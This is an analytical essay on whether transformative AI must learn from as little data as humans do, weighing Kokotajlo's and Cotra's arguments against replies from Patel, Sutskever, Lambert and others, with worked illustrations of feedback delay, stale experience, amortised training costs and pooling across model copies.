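# Does transformative AI need to learn from as little data as humans do?

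## The argument and where it came from

Some people argue that AI cannot transform the world until it can learn from about as little data as humans do. They expect that to take decades, so they conclude that transformative AI is decades away.

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition concerns effects, so a system could lack many human abilities and still meet it. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* defines it more loosely as AI that brings about "a new, qualitatively different future", and focuses on systems that could automate the work behind scientific and technological progress. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster than the prevailing rate. By that standard, a model trained in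 2020 would have had to make the economy double by about 2024.

Data efficiency, which many researchers call sample efficiency, is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* illustrates it with driving. A teenager learns to drive in under a hundred hours, while Waymo's driverless cars had logged millions of hours and were still working up to driving in snow and on highways. The essay also describes the term as probably a crude label for a mix of different abilities, which matters because an AI system learns in more than one way.

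### How a language model learns

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers measure the error in its guess and nudge each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The standard procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

In July 2020, Cotra sketched how a company might automate its customer-service calls this way. The sketch includes most of the training stages that developers still use. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of internet text one token at a time (a token is a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word on average). Developers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a smaller and more specialised collection, here the transcripts of recorded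 calls. Once the model is answering live calls, they improve it by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Customers or supervisors rate the model's calls, a second network learns to predict those ratings so that people need not score every call, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In programming or mathematics, the scoring can instead be done by a verifier, which is an automatic check such as a test suite or a proof checker.

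All these stages change the parameters. A model can also pick up a task from material in its current input, which is called in-context learning. For example, given three invoices and the ledger entries that a clerk made from them, it may produce the right entry for a fourth. In-context learning doesn't change the parameters, so the skill lasts only as long as the examples stay in the input. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience on the job, such as a new employee's improvement over the first year. For a machine, this means learning from experience after deployment.

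The complaint that AI learns slowly could be about training, which takes vast amounts of data, or about how the trained model handles something new, which sometimes takes only a few examples. People on both sides of the argument shift between these two meanings.

### The weak version

In January 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* criticized a family of arguments about AI timelines. These arguments conclude that transformative AI is not near because the brain has some important property that nobody knows how to give a machine and that evolution took a very long time to produce. His worked example was data efficiency. In the weak version of that argument, humans learn from far less data than AI systems do, and a person who learned as inefficiently as those systems would be severely disabled, so AI has a long way to go.

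However, humans would be just as data-efficient whether transformative AI were five years off or fifty. An observation supports the later date only if it is more likely in a world where that date is correct, and evolution had reason to produce fast learners in either case. An animal that needed ten times the experience to grow up would have a far longer childhood, and so would be more likely to be killed by a predator before it bred. Evolution would therefore have favoured hard-wired instincts and fast learning even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, could do everything a person does. Engineers can build the larger network, and training it for longer doesn't carry the risk of predation that a longer childhood does.

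Kokotajlo concluded that anyone making such an argument must show both that the property is probably necessary for transformative AI and that researchers will not work out how to get it fairly soon after they have networks of sufficient size and training time. He thought decent arguments for both claims existed in some cases, including data efficiency.

### The strong version

He then wrote that argument himself, in two dense paragraphs. Set out as premises, it goes like this:

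1. Some useful tasks come with plenty of data, such as call-centre work and truck driving, but AI that can do them will not be transformative.
2. Transformative AI will do things like managing corporations, leading armies, designing new chips and writing papers on AI theory.
3. An AI that learns those tasks more slowly than a human will find its skills obsolete by the time it has enough experience, or will have made a lot of expensive mistakes by then, or both.
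4. AI will not match human data efficiency for decades, because researchers have already tried for decades without success and a few orders of magnitude more computing power will not help much.

Premises 1 to 3 together amount to the necessity premise, the claim that transformative AI must be about as data-efficient as humans. Premise 4 is the difficulty premise. The conclusion depends on both. Even if transformative AI requires human-like data efficiency, the requirement won't delay it if a laboratory finds out next year how to achieve that efficiency. And human-like efficiency could be decades away without delaying transformative AI, if systems that need more data than humans can transform the world.

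The necessity premise also depends on premises 1 and 2 sorting tasks completely. It would be false if a single transformative task had abundant data, or if many data-rich jobs could together transform the economy, even if none could do so alone.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If a learner needs *n* examples of a decision and its outcome, and the world supplies *r* of them a year, it becomes competent after *n/r* years. That is too late if the lessons stay valid for only *t* years and *n/r* exceeds *t*. For example, a learner that needs two hundred examples of large acquisitions, at a company that makes two a year, would take a century to become competent. If a fraction *f* of its early decisions fail, with an average loss of *c* each, the total loss during learning is roughly *n × f × c*. Human executives get by because their *n* is small. But *r* and *c* vary enormously across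 the tasks in premise 2, so premise 3 is unlikely to hold equally well for all of them. A wrong turn in a paper on AI theory wastes an afternoon, while one in a war may destroy a division.

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, covers the same two mechanisms, delay and breakage. They discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, because developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from and people may not want AI tested on them in the meantime. But their examples are self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, and self-driving is very close to the truck driving that Kokotajlo placed among the data-rich tasks. Delay and breakage evidently slow AI down in that kind of work too, so they do not by themselves separate premise 1 from premise 2.

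Kokotajlo gave several arguments for premise 4. Neural networks become more data-efficient as they grow, but extending the trend by a few more orders of magnitude still leaves them less data-efficient than humans. Researchers could use the extra computing power to search automatically for better designs, but evolution's search took many generations of large populations, and a few orders of magnitude of extra power would cover only a small part of that. Finally, learning from little data does not seem to require a brain as large as a human's. If researchers have not made small networks learn efficiently after several decades, one more decade should not be enough to do the same for large ones.

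The first and last of these supports are in some tension. If size itself makes networks more data-efficient, failure with small networks is weaker evidence about large ones than the last support implies.

Kokotajlo called this a good argument, but when he asked himself whether he bought it, he answered "Not yet." He had made up claims that would persuade him if they were true, but he had not checked them, and some seemed false to him. He also suspected that a sceptic in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly against the aeroplane. The premises therefore describe what would have to be true for the argument to hold, and each needs its own evidence.

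### Cotra's original

Kokotajlo credited an argument in the third part of Cotra's 2020 report as his inspiration. The report estimates when the computing power to train a transformative model will become affordable. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, her framework treats computing power as the key bottleneck to AI progress, so it counts the difficulty of learning from few examples as adding to the computing power needed for training.

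She thought it likely that methods very similar to those of 2020 could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people do. Her examples of this data-rich work include telemarketing, scheduling, hunting down citations, and fiddly factory jobs such as tying knots and gluing. These tasks are short and repetitive, and developers can clearly specify the training data or practice environment.

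Cotra's reason for the necessity premise differs from the one in premise 3 and is arguably better. She saw two ways for a single model to raise growth tenfold. It could automate a wide range of jobs, which would require it to stand in for almost any worker and learn new skills on the job as a person does. Or it could speed up research on some other powerful technology by much more than ten times, which would require it to master unfamiliar fields with very little help, since human researchers could not keep up with it. Either way, the model would face situations that its training data did not fully cover, even if the world changed slowly and mistakes did little harm.

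Cotra attributed the difficulty more specifically to SGD, which applies the same kind of update to every data point, whereas a person can reason about what a particular piece of information implies. Decades of use had not made SGD dramatically more data-efficient, and she doubted that researchers would design a replacement by hand that came near human efficiency. She thought they were more likely to get there through meta-learning, in which SGD trains a model that has its own, better, internal way of learning. In-context learning is an early form of this. The in-context learning of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did not impress her much as learning, since a person could do most of the tasks in under a minute from the description alone.

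Meta-learning is expensive because every training example is itself an episode of learning something. Her name for the relevant quantity is the effective horizon length: how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The bill is then

training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^0.8

where *F* is the number of arithmetic operations that the model performs per second of experience, *H* is the horizon length in seconds, *P* is the number of parameters and *K* is a constant, about 1,700. The factor *K* × *P*^0.8 is the number of episodes.

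For example, she estimated the cost of training a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee and a mouse in scale, with about 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ operations per second. Training would take about 65 billion episodes and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or $200 million at her prices. (Her written calculation uses 10¹¹ as the parameter count, but the total matches 3 billion.) With a horizon of one year, the same model would cost nearly nine thousand times as much. Her default guess for a transformative model was a horizon of months or years, because the generations over which natural selection produced quick learners lasted about that long. She was not confident in this guess and listed reasons a shorter horizon might be enough. For instance, human raters can reward a promising early step without waiting for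 the final outcome, and a long decision may break up into short steps of reasoning that a model can learn separately.

In her report, human-like data efficiency could thus be achieved with enough computing power, and much of the wait was for that computing power to become cheap enough. Premise 4 is the blunter claim that a few orders of magnitude more computing power would not help much.

Two years later, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave up half of the argument. She wrote that the first transformative models probably do not need to learn new things very efficiently, because automating most of the work of AI research may be enough. She kept the premise that human-like data efficiency is hard to reach, since she had not seen much evidence in the meantime that machines could reach it easily.

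Forecasters now take three main positions. Some keep the necessity premise because they think world-changing work is full of situations with few precedents, which only a system that can learn from a handful of examples will handle well. Others think AI that needs far more data than humans do is enough, at least at first. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* takes this view furthest. It describes AI systems that become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre, then invent the highly data-efficient learning algorithm that people have failed to find. A third group thinks the focus on data efficiency is mistaken, because the data for much of the work in premise 2 does not exist. Nobody has recorded most of what a chief executive or a general considers before a decision, and often nobody finds out what the other choice would have led to.

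## The case that transformative work must be learned from few examples

The necessity premise looks most plausible when one pictures a particular job, such as running a large manufacturer. An AI system in that job might decide on a couple of acquisitions and perhaps one new factory a year, and it wouldn't know for several years whether the factory was a good idea. Faster chips would let it think longer about each decision, but the results wouldn't arrive any sooner. A slow learner in that position could face several different problems. Kokotajlo's third premise combines them, but they are worth separating because solving one may not solve the others.

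### Why experience runs out

Some decisions hardly ever come up. A general may fight one major war in a career, and a company may enter the Chinese market once.

The world changes while a slow learner waits for more examples. Part of what someone learned about running election campaigns when voters got their news from television no longer applies. Such changes make scarcity much worse, because they can limit how much useful experience a learner ever has.

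Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a role yields *r* informative outcomes a year, and each outcome loses half its relevance every *h* years. After *T* years, the learner's useful experience, counted in fresh outcomes, is

*r* × (*h* / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*))

The last bracket approaches 1 over time, so the total levels off at *r* × *h* / ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69. With 12 outcomes a year and a half-life of five years, the limit is about 87. At that point old outcomes lose value as fast as new ones add it, so a learner that needs thousands of outcomes never becomes competent.

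Needing more outcomes also slows a learner down well before it reaches the ceiling. A learner that needs 20 outcomes becomes competent in about two years, one that needs 40 takes four and a half years, and one that needs 80 takes nearly nineteen.

Real jobs are less regular than this. A new technology can suddenly make a decade of experience worthless, while some lessons, such as how to tell that a subordinate is hiding bad news, barely go stale. A learner may also be able to raise *r* by pooling experience with copies of itself. But the ceiling still appears whenever lessons arrive and go stale at steady rates.

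Mistakes are a separate problem because they can end the learning as well as cost money. Suppose each major decision by a novice carries a 2% chance of bankrupting the company or getting the novice removed. About two novices in three would survive 20 decisions, one in six would survive 87, and one in 600 million would survive a thousand. Learning such a job by trial and error over a thousand decisions is practically impossible, even if there are that many to make. The company could protect itself by giving the novice only small decisions at first, as it would with a person, but then most of the lessons would be about small decisions.

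### The price of slow feedback

Feedback delay, the time between a decision and the evidence of whether it was right, can be a problem even when examples are plentiful. Cotra tried to measure its effect on training with her "effective horizon length". In her formula, training takes a thousand times more computing power if feedback takes a thousand times longer to arrive.

The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. Cotra noted that OpenAI's system learned to play Dota, a team battle game, very well with a horizon of only about two minutes, although a game typically lasts about twenty. Its tactics in fast combat were good enough to make up for its mediocre strategy over the whole game.

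For a transformative model she assumed about 10¹⁶ operations per second and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain. She then considered three ranges for the horizon:

| Case | Range of horizons | Median horizon | Median training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
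| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ |

(Her text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, but her median for that range fits a start of about 12 days.) The median horizon grows a thousandfold from each case to the next, which accounts for most of the increase in computing power. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, and even her estimate for the short case is a hundred million times that.

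A real job mixes skills that take very different lengths of time, and Cotra did not know how to average them. If just 1% of the training must consist of year-long episodes, the average horizon is at least three and a half days. She also tried a model in which a fraction *q* of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes when *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years when *q* is 0.2, and the longer horizon requires about 150,000 times as much training compute. She wrote that differing intuitions about this mixture seemed to explain much of the disagreement over timelines among the people she had talked to.

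More computing power makes long-horizon training feasible only if the delay can be compressed. Cotra expected that a model trained over year-long episodes would have to run thousands of times a second, because otherwise the training would take too long in calendar time. People could then supply only a tiny part of its experience. She imagined many copies of the model competing and cooperating in simulated worlds. A simulation can run through a year of a customer's behavior in an afternoon. For a job that nobody can simulate, the main obstacle is the wait for real outcomes, which the formula leaves out.

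The calculation is now mostly of historical interest. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040, partly because she had come to think that training with short horizons was more likely to be enough. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of that year. She gave a 5% chance to a system that outdoes the world's leading expert in every domain, including statecraft and entrepreneurship.

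A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she doubted that many tasks have long horizons. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, but they can split a month-long software project fairly well, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller milestones. An AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might therefore be able to make progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because people on a project also benefit from a sense of the whole that a list of tasks doesn't capture.

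This argument is good when the work itself takes a long time, but weaker when feedback is delayed. A team can split the design of a factory into two-week pieces and check each one, but the company still has to wait years to find out whether it should have built the factory.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a further reason not to rely on the horizon figures in either direction. Cotra's very high and very low estimates of the computing power needed roughly cancelled out, so keeping only a middle case with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed her forecast. Her larger error was assuming that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was around 200%.

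People shorten the delay before feedback by judging how well they are doing along the way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take many thousands of steps before anyone scores the result, and it learns nothing until then. A value function, which is a learned estimate of how well things are going, lets the model learn sooner. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a mathematician who gives up on an approach after a thousand steps can learn right away not to start down that path again. Sutskever thinks a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours because they can tell immediately how badly they are driving.

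He also said that anything a value function makes possible can be done without one, only more slowly. But when a job offers a limited amount of useful experience, a slower learner may never learn enough to do it. The difficulty is acquiring the value function. An executive's sense that a merger is going badly is useful only if it is accurate, and a machine would have to learn that sense from the results of earlier mergers, which are scarce, or from something similar.

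### Work that cannot be replayed

Reinforcement learning has done best in programming and mathematics, and the usual explanation is that a verifier can check the answers there. Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that this explanation leaves out grindability, his term for whether a developer can run the same task repeatedly from the same starting point. Ordering a particular item from a website is also easy to verify, yet AI had improved much more slowly at using a computer than at writing code.

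For a programming task, a developer can give a thousand copies of a model identical copies of the software and see which attempts succeed. The developer can't send a thousand copies through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon will detect and block them. The developer can use imitations of common websites and applications instead, but building them still took a great deal of human labour in mid-2026. Patel expected AI to take over that labour, and he expected computer use to improve quickly once it did.

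Patel saw no such solution for building a business, winning court cases or helping a candidate win an election. The result takes months or years, and nobody can rerun a campaign with one speech changed to find out whether that speech mattered. The situation has also changed by the next attempt. Patel acknowledged that reinforcement learning researchers already recognise this as an open problem. He asked what practice environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson, who won a Senate seat in Texas in 1948. He concluded that an AI has to be sample-efficient to become proficient in most domains, because the relevant information appears only in small amounts of real experience.

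This version of the necessity premise gives a better reason for dividing jobs into data-rich and data-poor. Truck driving and war both involve delay and harmful mistakes. But a developer can replay many driving situations in a simulator, while a war in which the enemy is trying something new is much harder to replay.

A year earlier, Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, made a related argument about ordinary office work. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, but his main complaint was that they didn't improve. A model might start to match his taste after he rewrote four paragraphs of its draft, then lose that ability when the session ended. His human editors became very good by noticing small things over many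 months.

He compared the usual remedy, writing the model better instructions, to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistaken attempt and writing notes for the next, who has also never played. No set of notes would be good enough. He guessed that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

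thezvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* gathers several of the many replies. It answers the saxophone comparison by arguing that a model can receive far more than a page of notes. The model can work from hundreds of thousands of tokens of examples and write its own tools, and the user can return the same "student" to the same state as often as they like. The post also points out that employers accept slow and expensive learning in people, since a new doctor in the United States needs four years of medical school and then years of residency. The medical example helps less than it seems to, because medical students learn mostly from existing material and patients arrive every day, so medicine is far from the ceiling in the illustration above.

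Kokotajlo replied that he and Patel mainly disagreed about dates. He gave continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because he expected AI programmers to speed up the research that would produce it. Both men could therefore believe that learning on the job matters a great deal without believing it is decades away.

By 2026 Patel himself was describing how continual learning might work by the end of 2027. A model would spend a week on a real project. If the user was satisfied, training would change the underlying model to make the predictions it had made at the end of that week, when the whole project was in its input. The lessons would then last without anyone scoring each step. But the ordinary method of changing a model's parameters needs a lot of data. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does update one of its models from live use, but as the Dwarkesh Podcast essay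 notes, that model learns only which suggested edits programmers accept, and it learns this from more than 400 million requests a day. One company's internal habits will never generate that much data.

### Whether practice elsewhere carries over

A slow learner could avoid all of this if it did most of its learning elsewhere, as people often do. A new chief executive has usually learned most of what the job requires over decades in other jobs. By Patel's account, the laboratories are making a similar bet. They hope that after training on millions of tasks that a verifier can score, a model will plan, recover from errors and learn from its input well enough to cope with an unfamiliar job. If a model could hold six months of work in its input, it might not need lasting changes to its parameters either.

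Sutskever's best-known remark to Patel in the 2025 interview is about this bet: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the field. The other practises for a hundred hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said current models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

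His evidence was informal. He described models that did very well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduced a second one, and when asked to fix that, brought back the first. He partly blamed developers, who choose what models practise in reinforcement learning. He suspected that they often take their ideas from the tests on which they want a new model to score well. A model trained this way would look better on tests than at work even if it generalised fairly well. His remark is a well-placed researcher's judgement of the models of late 2025, and he gave no measurement of the gap.

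Sutskever argued that if people learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, they probably have a better general method of learning than machines do. Evolution might have given people a great deal of built-in knowledge about seeing and moving, which would make the comparison with machines unfair for those skills, but mathematics and programming are far too recent for that. He thinks machines can have a better learning method too, and said he had ideas about it that he couldn't discuss. He pictures a superintelligence as an extremely able fifteen-year-old who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

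Patel also has a smaller piece of evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that a model may do worse on long inputs if its developers trained it only on short ones. Patel took this as a hint that skill at short tasks doesn't carry over reliably to long ones, though he added that he might be reading too much into it. He probably was, because Amodei was explaining a technical limit on the length of a model's input. A model could overcome that limit and still be unable to run a business, or be able to run one without overcoming it.

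### How efficient is efficient enough?

If examples are scarce and go stale, mistakes are damaging, and practice elsewhere helps only a little, then AI must be able to learn a job from the experience the job supplies. It doesn't quite follow that AI must learn as efficiently as a person, because the limit comes from the job rather than from human performance. In the illustration, a learner that needs 80 outcomes is four times less efficient than one that needs 20, but it still becomes competent, though it takes a long time. A learner that needs 90 never does.

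Defenders of the premise can reply that the two standards are probably close together. People designed these jobs for other people to learn, and a company whose managers needed thirty years to become any good would reorganise the work. Most jobs therefore can't offer hundreds of times more experience than a person needs. That seems right, so a machine that needs a thousand times as many outcomes as a person would fail at many of these jobs, though one that needs two or three times as many might still learn them.

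Patel's estimate that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as people refers to training from the beginning, but for a model that takes over a company, the relevant number is how many *further* outcomes it needs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply to Patel appears in thezvi's collection, thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He said that reinforcement learning could do the same, though AI judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each adjustment. He thinks both are differences of degree and are shrinking. If he is right, AI could become good enough for one job after another without ever reaching the human level in general.

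Results may be a minor part of what people learn from. Suppose an executive wants to know whether a new way of choosing projects succeeds 60% of the time instead of the usual 50%. By ordinary statistical standards, it takes about 150 results to tell, and the role in the illustration provides at most the equivalent of 87. No learner could settle the question from those successes and failures alone. Executives who do improve must learn from other sources, such as early sales figures, customers' complaints or an understanding of why a project failed. A machine could use those sources too, and could read far more of them. Its success would depend mainly on how well it interpreted them, which a count of examples doesn't measure.

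A machine might also need little real experience but a great deal of simulated practice. EfficientZero, a game-playing system that Patel discusses in his 2026 essay, would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours. For every step it takes in the real game, it simulates dozens more. It therefore learns at least as fast as a person in terms of real playing time, but much more slowly in terms of total practice. Only real experience matters for the necessity premise, because simulated practice is easy to produce and mistakes in it do no real harm. Patel suggests that language models could one day practice this way in environments they build from their experience at work. He calls the idea speculative, since a business is far harder to simulate than a game.

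Cotra's version of the premise has a narrower gap, since it concerns what *a single model* could do *on its own*. In the same report, she allowed that people might make up for a model's weaknesses at long-horizon work while the model did the rest, and that the result might still count as transformative. Her example was a venture capitalist, much of whose job is studying one new company and deciding whether to invest. A model might learn to do that superbly while a person managed relationships that last for decades.

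The premise is strongest where there is an opponent. In a war or an election, the other side tries to make the learner's experience out of date, and the faster it adapts, the sooner that experience stops being useful. If a system needs three times as many battles as the opposing general to understand a new tactic, the tactic may have changed again by then. The system would have to learn about as fast as its opponent, or be so much better at everything else that it wins anyway.

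## The case that slow learners can still transform the world

People who think a slow learner could transform the world usually agree that today's AI learns slowly. They think it can make up for this by using far more data and computing power, by spreading the cost of training over an enormous amount of work, or by pooling what many copies learn. Some think AI only has to automate AI research, which would then produce a faster learner.

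### Birds and aeroplanes

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared the efficiency of animals and machines by multiplying each one's mass by the distance it travels on a joule of energy. By that measure, the Wright Flyer, the first aeroplane, was about fifty times less efficient than a wandering albatross. A Boeing 747 is still two to eight times less efficient, yet airlines have flown it across oceans for decades.

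Engineers did eventually build an aircraft more energy-efficient than the albatross. In 2022, AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone, to its comparison and found it about fifty times as efficient. That figure is rough, because it leaves out the energy that the drone gains from sunlight and the albatross from wind. But aeroplanes had changed travel and war long before anyone built the drone.

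Kokotajlo thinks data efficiency could turn out the same way. His imagined sceptic of 1895 could have insisted that a flying machine must be as energy-efficient as a bird, or that people would need decades to learn to control one. Both claims, which parallel the necessity premise and the difficulty premise respectively, would have been wrong.

He has other reasons, besides the dangers of a long childhood, for thinking that evolution would have made brains efficient anyway. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth much harder. Natural selection was already acting on millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it could refine the brain's design with few additional resources. Much of the brain's complexity may also have nothing to do with ability. An animal needs instincts that make it want to eat and breed, and an equally clever animal without them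 would leave fewer descendants.

Kokotajlo guessed that the power of engines relative to their weight, rather than efficiency, determined when people learned to fly. He found that the Wright Flyer's engine had a power-to-weight ratio close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. Their graph shows the ratio improving over time, and the first aeroplanes appeared around when it matched that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

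More engine power also makes the design problem easier. With an engine a hundred times stronger, Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine still would not have worked, but many crude designs would have, so somebody would soon have found one. Kokotajlo compares engine power to the size of a neural network and the length of its training. His milestone is a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime.

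The engine data have some gaps. Nanjajjar couldn't find figures for many engines, the weights for most of the steam engines include the rest of the locomotive, and the bird figure comes from a single species. Kokotajlo doubted that corrections would change the result much, and he is probably right. The larger problem is that flight is only one technology, which is why he called the case weak evidence.

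A commenter on his post offered nuclear fusion as a case with the opposite lesson. The sun shows that fusion works, and an optimist could have said that the key variables were temperature and pressure, and that stronger magnets would control the hot gas. Decades later, there are still no commercial fusion power stations. Another commenter replied that the sun is a bad benchmark, because it produces little power for its volume and a useful reactor must do far better. On that view, the optimist was right about the variables but should not have used the sun as the target.

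That reply saves Kokotajlo's method but makes it somewhat less useful, because a forecaster has to know in advance which variables matter and whether nature's level of them is enough. For intelligence, nobody knows either with much confidence. In the discussion, Kokotajlo suggested that a key variable is one that makes the whole problem easier as engineers get more of it. He thought computing power met this test, because developers can use it to search for better designs and to compensate for faults such as slow learning. The second commenter's counterexample was a tiny robot that can copy itself, since being able to place every atom exactly would not tell an engineer where the atoms should go.

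The analogy with flight has a further weakness. The owner of an inefficient aeroplane can buy more fuel, but an inefficient learner needs more examples, and for some jobs no more are available. The analogy is therefore a good reply to the claim that slow learning is disabling in itself, but a poor one where examples are scarce, as they are for a chief executive who makes two acquisitions a year.

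### Learning once and working billions of times

Where developers can buy examples, the cost of learning from many of them may hardly matter. Patel makes this case most clearly in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), although he is also a leading defender of sample efficiency. Training a person to program would make no sense if it required reading every public repository on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. The reading would take many times longer than a working life, and even someone who finished could work on only one project at a time. A model can do all that reading in a single training run, and its developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

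Suppose, using invented numbers, that it costs $100,000 to train a person who then works 60,000 hours over a career. The training adds about $1.70 to the cost of each hour. A model that costs a thousand times as much to train, $100 million, reaches the same training cost per hour after 60 million hours of work. That is how much 30,000 full-time employees work in a year, and many occupations employ far more people than that.

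The real process is about as wasteful as the example implies. Patel describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year supplying AI companies with expert work for their models to learn from. Teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of specialists, who write sample answers and scoring guides for tasks as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel takes the rapid growth in AI companies' revenue as evidence that the spending pays off anyway.

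In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compared the field's obsession with sample efficiency to the bad career strategy of working on your weaknesses instead of making the most of your strengths. He thought existing technology would make the coming models extremely transformative, while nobody could predict when a breakthrough in learning would come. Patel agreed that the current approach was valuable, but replied that if models could do so much without learning as people do, models that could also learn that way would be far more powerful and more frightening.

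Lambert had made the case at greater length in his newsletter, Interconnects. "We're no longer trying to build the bird," he wrote, comparing AI companies to engineers turning the Wright brothers' invention into a 737. He expects that a system with enough records of someone's work, and a good way of finding the relevant ones, will become indistinguishable from one that keeps learning. He concedes that harder work, such as original research in biology, requires skills that models will have to learn from scratch, because the internet doesn't have many examples.

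Patel's own best objection concerns skills that only a few people need. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook problem and said it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel agreed that it would be possible, but thought the researcher had missed why employers value people. The next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has many other small tasks, so building a training process for each laboratory and task would cost more than it was worth.

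Amortisation works badly here because the cost is spread over so few hours of work. Suppose that setting up the training costs $20,000, the task takes 50 hours a year, and the laboratory changes its slides after four years. The training then costs $100 per hour of work. A new technician might learn the same thing from a colleague in an afternoon.

This objection gets weaker as the set-up gets cheaper. If an AI agent can collect the slides, ask the biologist about the doubtful ones and train the classifier itself, the $20,000 cost might fall to $50. Greenblatt similarly suggested that an AI could probably run the training loop for Patel's podcast work. That would help with tasks that leave behind plenty of slides or transcripts, but not with a task that has come up only three times.

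Patel thinks the answer differs from job to job. Some jobs are predictable enough for developers to prepare a model for nearly everything that comes up, while others bring problems every day that are far from anything in training. He puts software engineering in the second group, and in June 2026 he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than it was then. But a technology can transform the economy without replacing everyone in an occupation, so the necessity premise could be false even if he wins that bet.

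### Pooling the experience of many copies

A human manager learns mostly from one career, but copies of a model could work at many firms and combine what they learn. That would provide more experience to learn from, as well as spread its cost. Patel describes a version of this idea that he credits to the AI researcher Beren Millidge: specialised agents do jobs and pass their lessons back to a central model.

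In the earlier illustration, a learner at one firm could never have more than the equivalent of about 87 fresh outcomes. If copies of one model did this job at 1,000 firms and shared everything, the limit would rise to about 87,000, as long as results at different firms were independent.

They usually aren't. A recession hurts most firms at once, so a thousand bad quarters may be largely one piece of news. If *k* firms each report an outcome every month, and the correlation between any two firms' outcomes is *ρ*, the standard formula for the number of independent firms they are worth is

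*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With 1,000 firms and a correlation *ρ* of 0.1, the result is about ten. More firms would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is ten here.

| Correlation between firms | What 1,000 firms are worth, in independent firms | Limit on useful outcomes | Most that any number of firms could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 87,000 | no limit |
| 0.001 | 500 | 43,000 | 1,000 |
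| 0.01 | 91 | 7,900 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 860 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 290 | 3.3 |

Even a tenfold gain would make a large difference. A model that needs 400 outcomes to become competent would never get there at one firm, but with the experience of 1,000 firms at a correlation of 0.1, it would take about four and a half years. A model that needs several thousand outcomes would still fail. If a person needs 20, pooling at this correlation makes up for a model needing perhaps forty times as many, but not a thousand times as many.

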